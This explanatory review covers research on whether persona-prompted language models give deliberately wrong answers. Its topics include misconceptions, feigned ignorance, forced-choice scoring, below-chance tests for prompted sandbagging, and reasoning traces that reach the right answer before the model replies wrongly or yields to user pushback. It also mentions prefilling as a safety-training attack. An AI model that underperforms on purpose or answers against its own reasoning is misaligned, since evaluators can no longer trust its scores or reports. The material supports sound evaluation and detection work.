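Other simulations also match the amount of error without matching its kind. *SWIM*, a 2026 study of simulated student essays, found that a prompted Claude model came close to weak writers' overall rate of grammatical errors, but mainly by making too many spelling and capitalisation mistakes, in sentences much simpler than the students' own. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier work on multiple-choice questions in which prompts meant to weaken a model could lower its score but didn't reliably reproduce learners' errors. According to the review in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), models told to play low-, average- and high-ability examinees didn't even consistently perform in that order.

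Predicting one person's answers is harder still. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 information about individual students and asked it to answer as each would. In four-option mathematics questions, it picked the student's actual answer 61 per cent of the time, close to the 64 per cent achieved by small models trained on each student's records. In chess, it predicted the player's actual move 23 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the trained models. The mathematics result probably overstates how well GPT-5.4 can imitate a student, because whenever the student was right, the model could match the answer just by solving the problem. Playing well helps less in predicting a chess player's next move, which is often neither the best one nor an obvious blunder.

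### Holding one misconception

Education researchers have known for decades that many pupils' mistakes follow rules. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "mal-rules", which means incorrect procedures that are applied consistently, such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A model that can follow a mal-rule on request can make errors that fit its persona.

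Some current models can deliberately give the wrong answers a less able person would give. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about short Python programs, two for each of 30 known misconceptions. One misconception is that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". In the example question, a program checks whether a list has anything in it and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and prints "safe", but a novice with the misconception expects an error from looking up the missing first item. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both answered all 60 questions correctly when asked normally. When asked to answer as someone with the relevant misconception, Opus picked the matching wrong answer on 58 questions and Sol on 57.

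Half of the questions were true-or-false, so the only wrong answer was the misconception's answer, and a model could succeed just by answering wrongly. The 30 four-option questions are stronger evidence. Opus gave the right answer to two questions overall and never chose an unrelated wrong option, so it must have matched the misconception on at least 28 of the 30. Random wrong answers would have matched on roughly a third of them. It's hard to explain this as damaged reasoning, since the model had to follow the program under a false rule to find the misconception's answer.

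Smaller models did worse, and the kind of training also seems to matter. Qwen3-coder:30b solved 58 of the 60 questions normally, but it followed the misconception on only 27 and gave the right answer to 32. Its reasoning traces began by assuming the misconception but switched midway to solving the problem. The general-purpose Qwen3:30b followed the misconception 86.7 per cent of the time. Yeltekin suggests that training on large amounts of correct code biases coding models towards the right answer.

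The task was also unusually easy to act out, because the prompt described the misconception and the options included the answer it leads to. When models have to invent the errors themselves, the errors are less realistic. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could produce varied faulty code, but not all of it reflected misconceptions that people have.

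A simulated misconception may also be short-lived. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven open-weight models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then sent feedback from a teacher. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong. A student who really takes the smaller digit from the larger should change 63 to 57 after an explanation of borrowing, and should mostly be puzzled by advice about something else. Do and colleagues measure this with

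selective flip score = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*g)

where *F* is the share of replies that switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback respectively. A score of 1 would mean that the model corrects itself only when the feedback addresses the misconception. The measured scores ran from 0 to 0.14. With the basic prompt on arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96 per cent of the time after targeted feedback, 94 per cent after misaligned feedback and 93 per cent after generic feedback. Llama-3.3-70B was a little more selective, at 91, 89 and 73 per cent.

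The prompt stated the wrong answer without naming the misconception, so the models had to work out the faulty rule from a single answer. That can't be the whole problem, because when Do and colleagues asked the models to explain the wrong answer first, several of the stronger ones wrote reasoning that fitted the misconception, then dropped it as soon as the feedback arrived. The experiment also didn't include real pupils for comparison, and some pupils would presumably find their mistake after being told only that they had made one.

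The researchers supplied the wrong answers, so this experiment tests whether a model can keep up an error, not whether it would choose one. If a model with a persona corrects a wrong answer after being told "That's wrong, try again", it was able to answer correctly, but its first answer could have been role-play or a slip. Training can make the role-play more durable. Qwen3-4B's selective flip score on the arithmetic problems rose by about 0.56 after it was trained on examples of students who changed their minds only for relevant feedback.

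### Knowledge that leaks through the role

A model may feign ignorance well when asked directly whether it knows something, but less well in its other answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested this with 145,560 trials on five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families. They had personas rate obscure real things, such as food supplements, household chemicals and brands, on scales from 1 to 7. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllium husk" with "Psyllyer humb". A persona that knows nothing about either item should rate the two about the same.

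In a check on two of the models, the prompt told the persona that it had never heard of a real item, then asked whether it knew the item. In 96 questions per model, the persona never claimed that it did. In the rating experiment, the models still rated real items with a good reputation 0.324 points higher than their twins when the prompt included the same statement of ignorance. The gap appeared in all five models, from 0.19 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

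These personas rated the real items only partly as if they knew them. In a version that gave the persona little relevant knowledge but didn't say it had never heard of the item, the average rating was 3.37 for the invented twins and 3.89 for the real items. An expert persona, which could use what the model knew, gave the real items 5.51. The low-knowledge persona's rating of the real items was therefore about a quarter of the way from its rating of the twins to the expert's rating of the real items.

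Items with a bad reputation gave mixed results. Real household chemicals scored 0.565 points below their twins on a scale about a documented hazard, while real brands scored 0.631 points above theirs on a scale about intent to buy. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out in the average over all domains. Lee and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a name and knowledge of the facts both affect the ratings.

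The twins aren't perfect controls. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because a husk sounds like part of a plant. Lee and colleagues say that measuring how unrealistic the personas are still requires ratings from people who don't know the items.

Newer models can be much better at keeping information out of a character's speech. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, a character was asked about a remark that was in the model's prompt but that the character couldn't hear or understand. The researcher measured how much more often replies named the hidden fact than a matched alternative. The difference was 67 to 72 percentage points across 11 open-weight models, but at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol and at most 5.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 26 points in one condition but fell to 3 when the model reasoned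 for longer.

Success sometimes depended on details that shouldn't matter: Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene description changed. The task is also easier than feigning ignorance on an exam, because the character only has to leave out one marked fact. A model playing a weak chemistry student has to hold back knowledge spread throughout its weights and come up with a plausible wrong answer.

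### Models and people told to feign

Clinical psychologists have long studied how healthy people fake illness, so we can compare a model's acting with a person's. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses a study in which university students filled in a questionnaire on 20 post-traumatic symptoms. Of the students, 69 had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to feign an injury for a tuition discount. The paper had 17 models play all three roles.

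The human feigners were subtle. They didn't raise their total scores, and they answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total. When the models switched from playing an injured student to playing a feigner, 15 of the 17 raised both their total and their share of "extremely" answers. The models were unrealistic even when playing genuine patients, answering "not at all" at most 37% as often as injured students with the same total. They gave the character a little of nearly every symptom, while real patients have some symptoms and not others.

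The models also overstated severity on a depression questionnaire. When the prompt called the depression mild, their median total was 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

The simulated patients were too ill, and the simulated fifth-graders were too clever. One possible reason is that a symptom questionnaire has no correct answers, so the model can exaggerate freely, whereas on an exam it has to avoid correct answers it could otherwise give. If so, the patient results are weak evidence about whether models can fail exams on purpose, but they do suggest that a model that takes on a role may exaggerate it. A persona associated with a small weakness could then produce a large drop in scores.

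### Could a large drop be an act?

The fifth-grader results count against role-play as the explanation. If an explicit instruction to be ten years old lowers one model's score by a few points at most, it would be strange for role-play to lower another model's score by more than a third when the persona is only physically disabled. A model that acts a persona poorly also tends to drift back to the right answer and score too high. Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no persona effects in newer models, which fits this too.

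But ChatGPT-3.5 may have played a weak student more readily than later models. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the June 2023 release, which produced most of Gupta and colleagues' results, played students at five levels of ability. Its accuracy generally rose with the level on all three exams. The same prompt didn't work well on the November 2023 release or on an early GPT-4. So the model with the best-documented drops in score under a persona could adjust its score to a role, at least roughly, though the lower scores could have come from worse reasoning as well as from deliberate errors.

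Further training as an assistant may partly explain why it is harder to make later models act ignorant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, found that base models imitate human dialogue more closely than versions of the same models trained as assistants. They compared conversations, though, so it isn't clear how far this finding applies to exams.

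If a current model's score drops sharply when it is given a one-line persona with no stated limits, in-character error seems a weak first guess, and it makes sense to check for refusals and problems with answer extraction first. In-character error is a much better guess when the prompt spells out what the character gets wrong, as Yeltekin's did. The 2023 prompts fall between these cases because they demanded strict immersion but left the model to decide what the character couldn't do.

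## What do forced-answer formats reveal?

Forced choice gets answers to questions a model would otherwise refuse. In the worked example on refusals, it would replace the range of possible scores, 42 to 72, with a single number. It can also show that a model does worse than guessing, which may mean it is avoiding the right answers.

### Three ways to force an answer

The simplest way to force an answer is to tell the model to reply with one letter. The model can still refuse, and the instruction can change the score by itself. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on 14 benchmarks with and without a direct instruction in the prompt. On easy school-science questions, the instruction lowered accuracy in six of the eight models, by 11.5 to 29.9 points. On MMLU, it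 raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9 to 70.2 per cent. The persona and baseline prompts therefore need exactly the same answer instruction.

Restricted decoding is stricter. A model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The program blocks every token except the option letters, so the model can't refuse.

The third method is to read the probabilities of the option letters and take the highest, without having the model write anything. This gives the same letter as restricted decoding when the program always picks the most probable token. It also keeps the probabilities, so researchers can see how close the model came to another answer. But it needs access to those probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could not use the method on Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning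 models it covered.

### When the model was about to write something else

Restricted decoding and probability scoring both return a letter even if the model was very unlikely to write one. Suppose a persona prompt makes "As" by far the most likely first word, as in "As a physically disabled person, I can't…". The letters A to D might then have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 per cent. If the program rescales these to add up to 100 per cent, B gets 60 per cent and looks like a fairly confident answer, although the model was about to refuse.

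Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a similar failure without personas. They showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question instead. In one case, the scoring program still returned a forecast even though the model gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion.

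The researchers compared these forecasts with whether a reader model got each question right. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they wrote the start of the forecasting model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them, and treating a total below one half as a warning. A score can still be useful when the total is low. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but the rescaled scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86 on trivia questions.

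A program that looks only at the first token may also record a letter the model didn't choose. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", which would be recorded as A. Personas could make this error more common, since a reply like "A person like me wouldn't know" also starts with A.

Their remedy, like that of Guo and colleagues, is prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:". This raised the eight models' average scores across the 14 benchmarks by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Prefilling comes from attacks on safety training, in which a planted opening gets a model to continue with something it would otherwise refuse, so it should also work on refusals under a persona. The wording matters in a persona study because "The correct option is:" may pull the model out of its role, while "I'd go for"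 lets it answer in character. If the gap closes only with the first wording, the model may have stopped playing the persona.

### What the format takes away and adds

A model that has to start with an answer letter can't write out its steps first. This makes the score harder to interpret, because a persona could lower scores partly by making those steps worse. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent at baseline and 50 under a persona when it can reason in writing, but 60 and 58 when it must answer with a letter. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 2. Refusals might explain the original gap, but so might worse written reasoning, because the letter format also removes written reasoning from both conditions.

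A compromise is to let the model write out its reasoning under the persona before requiring it to choose an answer letter. This keeps the reasoning, but a model that has just written that it can't do arithmetic may then choose a wrong letter consistent with that claim.

Listed options also give a model help that an open question doesn't. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple choice measures the ability to tell answers apart, which isn't the same as the ability to produce one. If the options for 17 × 24 include 300 and 407, a model can rule them out by working out only that the last digit must be 8. A forced-choice score can therefore be higher than the score on the same questions without options, even if the model never refuses.

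### Worse than guessing

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, and would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten in a row wrong.

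Neuropsychologists call this approach symptom validity testing. In a typical version, a person who reports memory loss sees a series of pictures and later has to say which of two pictures was in the series. Someone who remembers nothing would still get about half right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the person recognised the right pictures and chose the wrong ones.

The same reasoning works with four options. If a model guesses on *n* questions and has a chance *p* of being right on each, then

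expected number correct = *np*, with standard deviation √(*np*(1 − *p*))

On 200 four-option questions, guessing gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A model that gets 30 right is about 3.3 standard deviations below that average. The exact binomial probability of getting 30 or fewer by guessing is about 0.0004, or one in 2,400, so guessing is a poor explanation for such a score.

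This calculation only works if the model answers every question. If a model scores 50 per cent on a chemistry test at baseline, a relative drop of 69 per cent, the largest that Gupta and colleagues found for the religious persona, would leave it at 15.5 per cent. That is well below 25 per cent, but when refusals are marked as wrong, such a score isn't evidence that the model was avoiding right answers.

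Worse-than-chance scores can also come from a consistent mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 study, had six recent models match three answers per session to their authors by age. One model got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, though nobody had told it to fail. Random matching would do so in about 14. The model's errors tended in a particular direction, as they would if it wrongly associated certain writing styles with certain ages.

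The same thing would happen to a real novice who faced questions designed around their misconception. To show that a model is avoiding answers it could give, a researcher also needs to test it on the same questions without the persona. If it gets them right in that test, ignorance and a general misconception are both unlikely, but the persona could still have introduced a false rule that the model follows.

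The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) gives a similar caution about human test-takers. It cites clinical criteria that treat a below-chance score as the best evidence of faking "short of confession", but adds that such a score implies intent without revealing the motive. A model's motive is at least as hard to infer from its score, because the model might be following the persona, obeying a separate instruction or hiding an ability.

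### Why the test misses most feigning

Below-chance testing has high specificity, meaning it rarely misclassifies a genuinely impaired person as a feigner, but much lower sensitivity, the share of feigners it detects. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which it correctly classified about 95 per cent of genuine performers but only 40 to 60 per cent of feigners. About 40 per cent of feigners said they had picked wrong answers. Another 45 to 50 per cent had deliberately mixed right and wrong answers so that their scores would look like guessing.

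More answer options per question make the test less sensitive. Suppose a model knows the answers to 160 of 200 questions and guesses on the other 40. The table gives the highest score significantly below chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and how many of the 160 known answers the model would have to avoid, on average, to score that low.

| Options per question | Expected from guessing | Highest significant score | Known answers the model must avoid |
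|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 93 of 160 (58%) |
| 4 | 50 | 39 | 131 of 160 (82%) |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 152 of 160 (95%) |

With four options, a model that deliberately missed half of the answers it knew would still get about 90 right, far above chance. Most personas give a model no reason to miss more than that, since someone who is "bad at chemistry" still gets plenty of chemistry questions right. The average drop for the physically disabled persona in the 2023 study could take a model from 60 per cent to below 40, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Testing for below-chance scores would not have detected that drop, whatever its cause.

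Well-chosen questions may make below-chance scores more likely. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with reported head injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. On two of the tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores, presumably because people who were feigning thought failure would be more believable there. For a persona, the equivalent would be subjects it is stereotypically bad at, such as science for the religious persona. Testing many subjects separately increases the chance that at least one score will be low by luck, so each subject needs a stricter threshold.

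### Small models told to do badly

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10 per cent. They had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

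One prompt told the models to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. Doing badly on purpose in a test of ability is called sandbagging. Three other prompts, each used on about a third of the questions, told the models to answer as a struggling undergraduate, to disagree with the consensus answer, or to pick the option least likely to be correct. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four subjects.

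| Prompt | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Deliberately underperform | 43% | 26% | 39% |
| Struggling undergraduate | 44% | 39% | 44% |
| Contrarian | 38% | 16% | 34% |
| Least likely option | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Cacioli's criterion, set in advance, was that at least 3 of the 12 model-subject combinations had to score significantly below chance when the models were told to underperform, but none did. The lowest score was Llama's in law, at 15.6 per cent. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same letter as before on 61 to 89 per cent of questions, depending on the subject.

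The struggling undergraduate is the closest of these prompts to an ordinary persona, and it changed accuracy very little. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy stayed within 5 points of its level under the ordinary prompt, and in the other, Phi in physics, it rose by 8. This fits the result for the simulated fifth-graders, who also scored far too high on the test.

Under "Pick the least likely", two models' scores fell sharply, Qwen's to 2.4 per cent in economics and Phi's to 3.0 per cent in both economics and psychology. The law results were less clear. Qwen scored 12 per cent, and Phi's 8.4 per cent is well within what guessing could produce on about 167 questions. Law was also one of their weakest subjects, and a model can't reliably avoid the correct answer if it can't identify it.

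So Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the prompt told them exactly what to do, but they didn't when it only asked them to do badly. A typical persona prompt is even vaguer, so a score that stays above chance under a persona is weak evidence against in-character errors.

### Rotating the options

Llama followed the instruction to underperform mostly by favouring certain answer letters. It chose E for 31.8 per cent of questions and F for 26.1 per cent, although an even spread would give each letter 10 per cent. On physics questions where the right answer was E, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by almost 33 percentage points.

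The order of the options was fixed, so E and F might just have contained tempting wrong answers. To check this, Cacioli ran a second preregistered study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), using the same models and the same 2,000 questions. For each question, a program shifted the ten options by a random number of places, with those at the end wrapping round to the start. Llama's choices should move with the options if it was choosing by content, and stay at the same letters if it was choosing by position.

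The planned main analysis was ambiguous. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3 per cent of questions, below the 50 per cent minimum Cacioli had set for a position habit. It chose the same content in its new position on 19.7 per cent and did neither on the other 43 per cent. A repeat with some randomness in the model's choices was even less clear, with the same three figures at 18.1, 17.2 and 64.6 per cent.

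The overall spread of letters gave a much clearer result. Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of questions before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it, even though the content at E had changed every time. The shares for F and G also barely changed. After the rotation, Llama was right on 72.1 per cent of questions when the correct answer was at E and on 4.3 per cent when it was at A. Under the ordinary prompt, rotation made almost no difference to its accuracy.

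Cacioli describes this as a pull towards a group of positions rather than a fixed rule, which seems right. The 50 per cent threshold rests on the assumption that a model with a position habit would pick the same letter nearly every time, but a model with the habit can also drift between E, F and G as the content changes. But this explanation came after the main test had failed, and it is based on one model. The habit also varied between the studies. Llama chose E much more often in the second than in the first, and Phi's earlier preference for J disappeared.

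The 72.1 per cent figure also suggests that Llama still recognised some correct answers. If only position mattered, Llama should have picked E about equally often whether or not E was right. About a tenth of the correct answers would be at E, so Llama's overall rate of 49.9 per cent implies that it picked E roughly 47 per cent of the time when E was wrong. Llama was therefore about 25 percentage points more likely to choose E when E was correct, whereas avoiding correct answers would have made it less likely to do so.

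### What a score near chance leaves open

A model whose score falls to about 25 per cent on four-option questions may be unable to answer them. It may also favour one option position, since a model that always picks C will score 25 per cent if the answer key is balanced. Or it may be role-playing carelessly and picking letters without working out the answers. A model playing a character who mixes right and wrong answers, as many human feigners do, could also score about 25 per cent.

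A model's habit of picking one position can look like avoidance of correct answers. If B is the correct answer to only 30 of the 200 questions in the worked example, a model that always picks B gets 30 right. The binomial calculation gives a score that low a probability of one in 2,400, but the model has shown no knowledge of the answers. The simplest protection is to ask each question four times and rotate the options so that the right answer appears once in every position. A model that always picks B then scores exactly 25 per cent.

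Researchers should also compare how often the model picks each letter under the persona and at baseline. Cacioli summarises the spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model uses all the letters equally and 0 when it always uses the same one. In the second study, the instruction to underperform lowered Llama's entropy from 0.972 to 0.681. Researchers should also check whether the model picks a given letter more often when that letter is the correct answer than when it isn't. A higher rate when the letter is correct suggests that some knowledge still influences the answers, while a lower rate suggests avoidance or a systematic mistake.

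A model's own account of its guessing can't replace these checks. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social-bias tests, examined replies in which models said they were choosing at random or couldn't tell. On one dataset, 99.6 per cent of such answers from gpt-oss-120B were not random by the study's measure, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Do larger models avoid the right answer?

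The models Cacioli tested had at most 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, which may have strengthened their tendency to favor certain answer positions. Cacioli suggests that more capable models might fake failure by using the content of the options, in which case they could score below chance and their spread of answer letters could look normal.

Some evidence comes from larger models. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, told models that it was of "paramount importance" to get most questions wrong, then added random noise to their weights to see whether their scores would recover. On school-science questions, noise raised Phi-3-medium's score about tenfold. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, its original score must have been about 10 per cent or less, well below the 25 per cent expected from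 guessing among four options. Llama-3.1-70B's score on the same questions rose only 2.7-fold, which doesn't show that it started below chance.

Yeltekin's programming questions are a more recent case. Claude Opus 5 got 2 of 60 right when playing a novice. Random guessing would get about 22, so the model clearly could avoid right answers while playing a character.

But both experiments told the model to be wrong or described the mistake to make, which an ordinary persona prompt doesn't do. The one-line personas that Sorokovikova and colleagues tested hardly changed the scores. Below-chance testing is most useful when a persona produces a very large drop. For smaller drops, the model's written reasoning may be better evidence of the cause than its answer letters.

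## Can the model's written reasoning show why an answer was wrong?

Two reasoning traces can end at the same wrong option for different reasons. Researchers can therefore sort the traces that led to wrong answers into a few kinds and compare the counts under the persona with those at baseline.

### Sorting the traces

The table sorts five invented reasoning traces for a model playing someone who has always been bad at arithmetic. The model is asked for 17 × 24 and given the options (A) 300, (B) 398, (C) 408 and (D) 418.

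| Code | Invented trace | Reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | "A is a nice round number. I'll go with that." | (A) | Unclear, since the model didn't try |
| Stated inability | "I never learned to multiply numbers this big." | No answer | Refusal, probably in character |
| Right result, then changed | "340 and 68 make 408. But I always forget to carry, so 398." | (B) | In-character error |
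| Wrong step | "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so 398." | (B) | In-character error or capability loss |
| Right result lost in formatting | "340 and 68 make 408." | "Four hundred and eight, I reckon" | Answer-channel failure |

The changed result and the wrong step both lead to (B), so the letter alone can't distinguish them. The changed result is much more informative, because the model produced 408 under the persona prompt and then gave a different answer. With the wrong step, the model may have made a real mistake, or it may have written 58 because a character like this would, and the text would be the same either way.

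Even without a persona, models sometimes reach a right answer in their reasoning and then change it, so a count of changed results is hard to interpret without the same count at baseline. Some traces fit two codes, for instance when the model writes that it never learned to multiply and then multiplies correctly. It seems best to choose the code from the calculation and record the claim separately, like a disclaimer in a reply.

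*Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety study of models with personas, compared reasoning traces by counting keywords for categories such as recognising harm or recalling a policy. One sentence could count towards several categories, and the paper describes the counts as heuristic. Keywords would work even less well for arithmetic, where a wrong step may differ from a right one by a single digit.

### Reaching 10 and answering 4

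Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, give a real example of a changed result. They wanted realistic working for wrong answers, so they told Claude Sonnet 4 to write as a confident seventh-grader who arrives at a particular wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a packet of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 to taste a stew, and she has 12 when she sets the table. The model wrote *x* − 3 + 5 = 12, where *x* is the number of spoons in the packet, and correctly found that *x* = 10. But it had to reach 4, so it then subtracted 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

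Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". A failed calculation didn't cause the wrong answer here. But the example is weaker evidence about ordinary persona prompts, because this prompt specified the wrong answer. The prompt also gave the correct answer, 10, and told the model not to refer to it, so the 10 in the trace doesn't prove that the model could have found the answer unaided.

A second model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 26,584 of these traces for realism and gave 23.8 per cent of them the lowest score. The scoring rules reserved that score mainly for correct-then-fudge traces and for traces with broken arithmetic or invented numbers, but the paper doesn't report how many of each there were. The scoring model also missed some clear cases. In one trace that passed the filters, the model correctly works out that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, then switches to 60 because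 the driver "already drove at 60 mph". In another, it reaches the correct answer of 11 bracelets and doubles it. A persona study that used a model to code traces would probably miss some changed results too, especially when the trace includes a weak reason for the change.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

A model can also write 408 in its trace and then pick (B) without explanation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) measured this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* by scoring each response twice. The first score recorded whether the final answer was right. For the second, a judge model read only the trace, without the question or the answer key, and reported which answer the trace reached, if any.

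The experiment studied how models respond when users push back, without using personas. After the model answered a question, the user challenged it for eight rounds without offering new evidence, for example by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and concluded in its reasoning trace that the answer was C, but replied D.

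The table covers the first time a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It shows how often the written reasoning still ended at the right answer, and how many switches each figure is based on.

| Model | General knowledge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.7% of 67 | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 |
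| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning written in the reply | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 |

On grade-school maths problems, the figure for Qwen3-32B with thinking on was 32 per cent of 25 switches. The answer to such a problem is the last number in the calculation, so the written reasoning and the answer are less likely to differ.

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel creates the gap between trace and answer. The percentages overstate this effect because they are shares of switches, and thinking also made the model switch less often. Qwen3-32B switched on 30.1 per cent of the general-knowledge questions with thinking off and 12.0 per cent with it on. Switches after a right trace rose from about 4 to 6 per cent of all questions, while switches after a wrong or unclear trace fell from about 26 to 6 per cent. The main effect of thinking was that the user argued the model into a wrong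 conclusion less often. It only slightly increased how often the model reasoned correctly and then answered wrongly.

These cases don't seem to be mistakes by the judge. When GPT-4o read 100 of the traces, it found the same answer as the judge in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different answer in one. The correct letter was also the most probable next letter right after the trace in 84 per cent of these cases, so the model apparently changed its answer while writing its reply.

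The same two scores would work for personas. If a persona produced many correct traces followed by wrong answers, and the baseline produced few of them, capability loss would be a poor explanation for those errors. But the scores wouldn't distinguish role-play from answer-channel failure, since a model playing a bad student and a model biased towards one letter could both write 408 and pick (B). Rotating the answer options would help tell them apart.

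### Does the model think in character?

Reasoning models with personas might often solve the problem plainly in the trace and then answer in character. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that reasoning models used for role-play tend to forget the role and concentrate on the task, and that they reason in formal, structured prose that doesn't suit the character. In one of their experiments, forcing a role-playing model to reason for longer lowered its average score on a role-play benchmark from 3.57 to 3.05. If a trace did contain a plain solution, researchers studying personas could compare the model's own solution with the character's answer.

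A model can be trained to write its reasoning in character. Tang and colleagues had a reasoning model write traces guided by a character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation, then trained Llama-3-8B to imitate them. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer fact-based reasoning in analytical scenes and reasoning from the character's knowledge in story scenes. Because of that second stage, the model might still drop the role on an exam question. The benchmarks tested role-play and social skills, so they don't show whether it does.

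A wrong step is harder to interpret when the model reasons in character. "17 × 4 is 58" looks like a slip in plain reasoning, but it may be part of the role-play if the model writes the whole trace in the voice of someone who hates arithmetic. A prompt can also make a model reason in character without special training, as it did when Ikram and colleagues had the model write as a seventh-grader.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning refers to a role that nobody assigned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's o3-mini trained with rewards for incorrect advice. Their reasoning referred to alternative personas, such as "AntiGPT", on many more prompts than the reasoning of versions rewarded for correct advice. An explicit mention like this is useful evidence of role-play, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model was not role-playing.

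### Arguing for the answer that suits the persona

A persona may also make one answer more attractive and lead the model to argue for it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses "motivated reasoning" for traces that rationalise an answer the model had already settled on. The study tested hints, such as a note that an expert favours option A. A response counts as motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both end at the hinted option, and either may include a plausible argument. A model that read the whole trace predicted motivated responses no better than a classifier that used only hidden states from before the trace began.

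For a persona, the hint would be whatever answer suits the character. For example, a model playing a lifelong campaigner against a drug might be given a table of trial results showing that the drug works. It might then find a flaw in the trial that it wouldn't otherwise have looked for. Each step of its reasoning could be defensible, so the coding scheme might not reveal an error. A better test would show the same figures twice, once for the drug that the character opposes and once for an unfamiliar skin cream. If the model misread only the table about the drug, the persona's views would be a more likely cause than general difficulty with tables.

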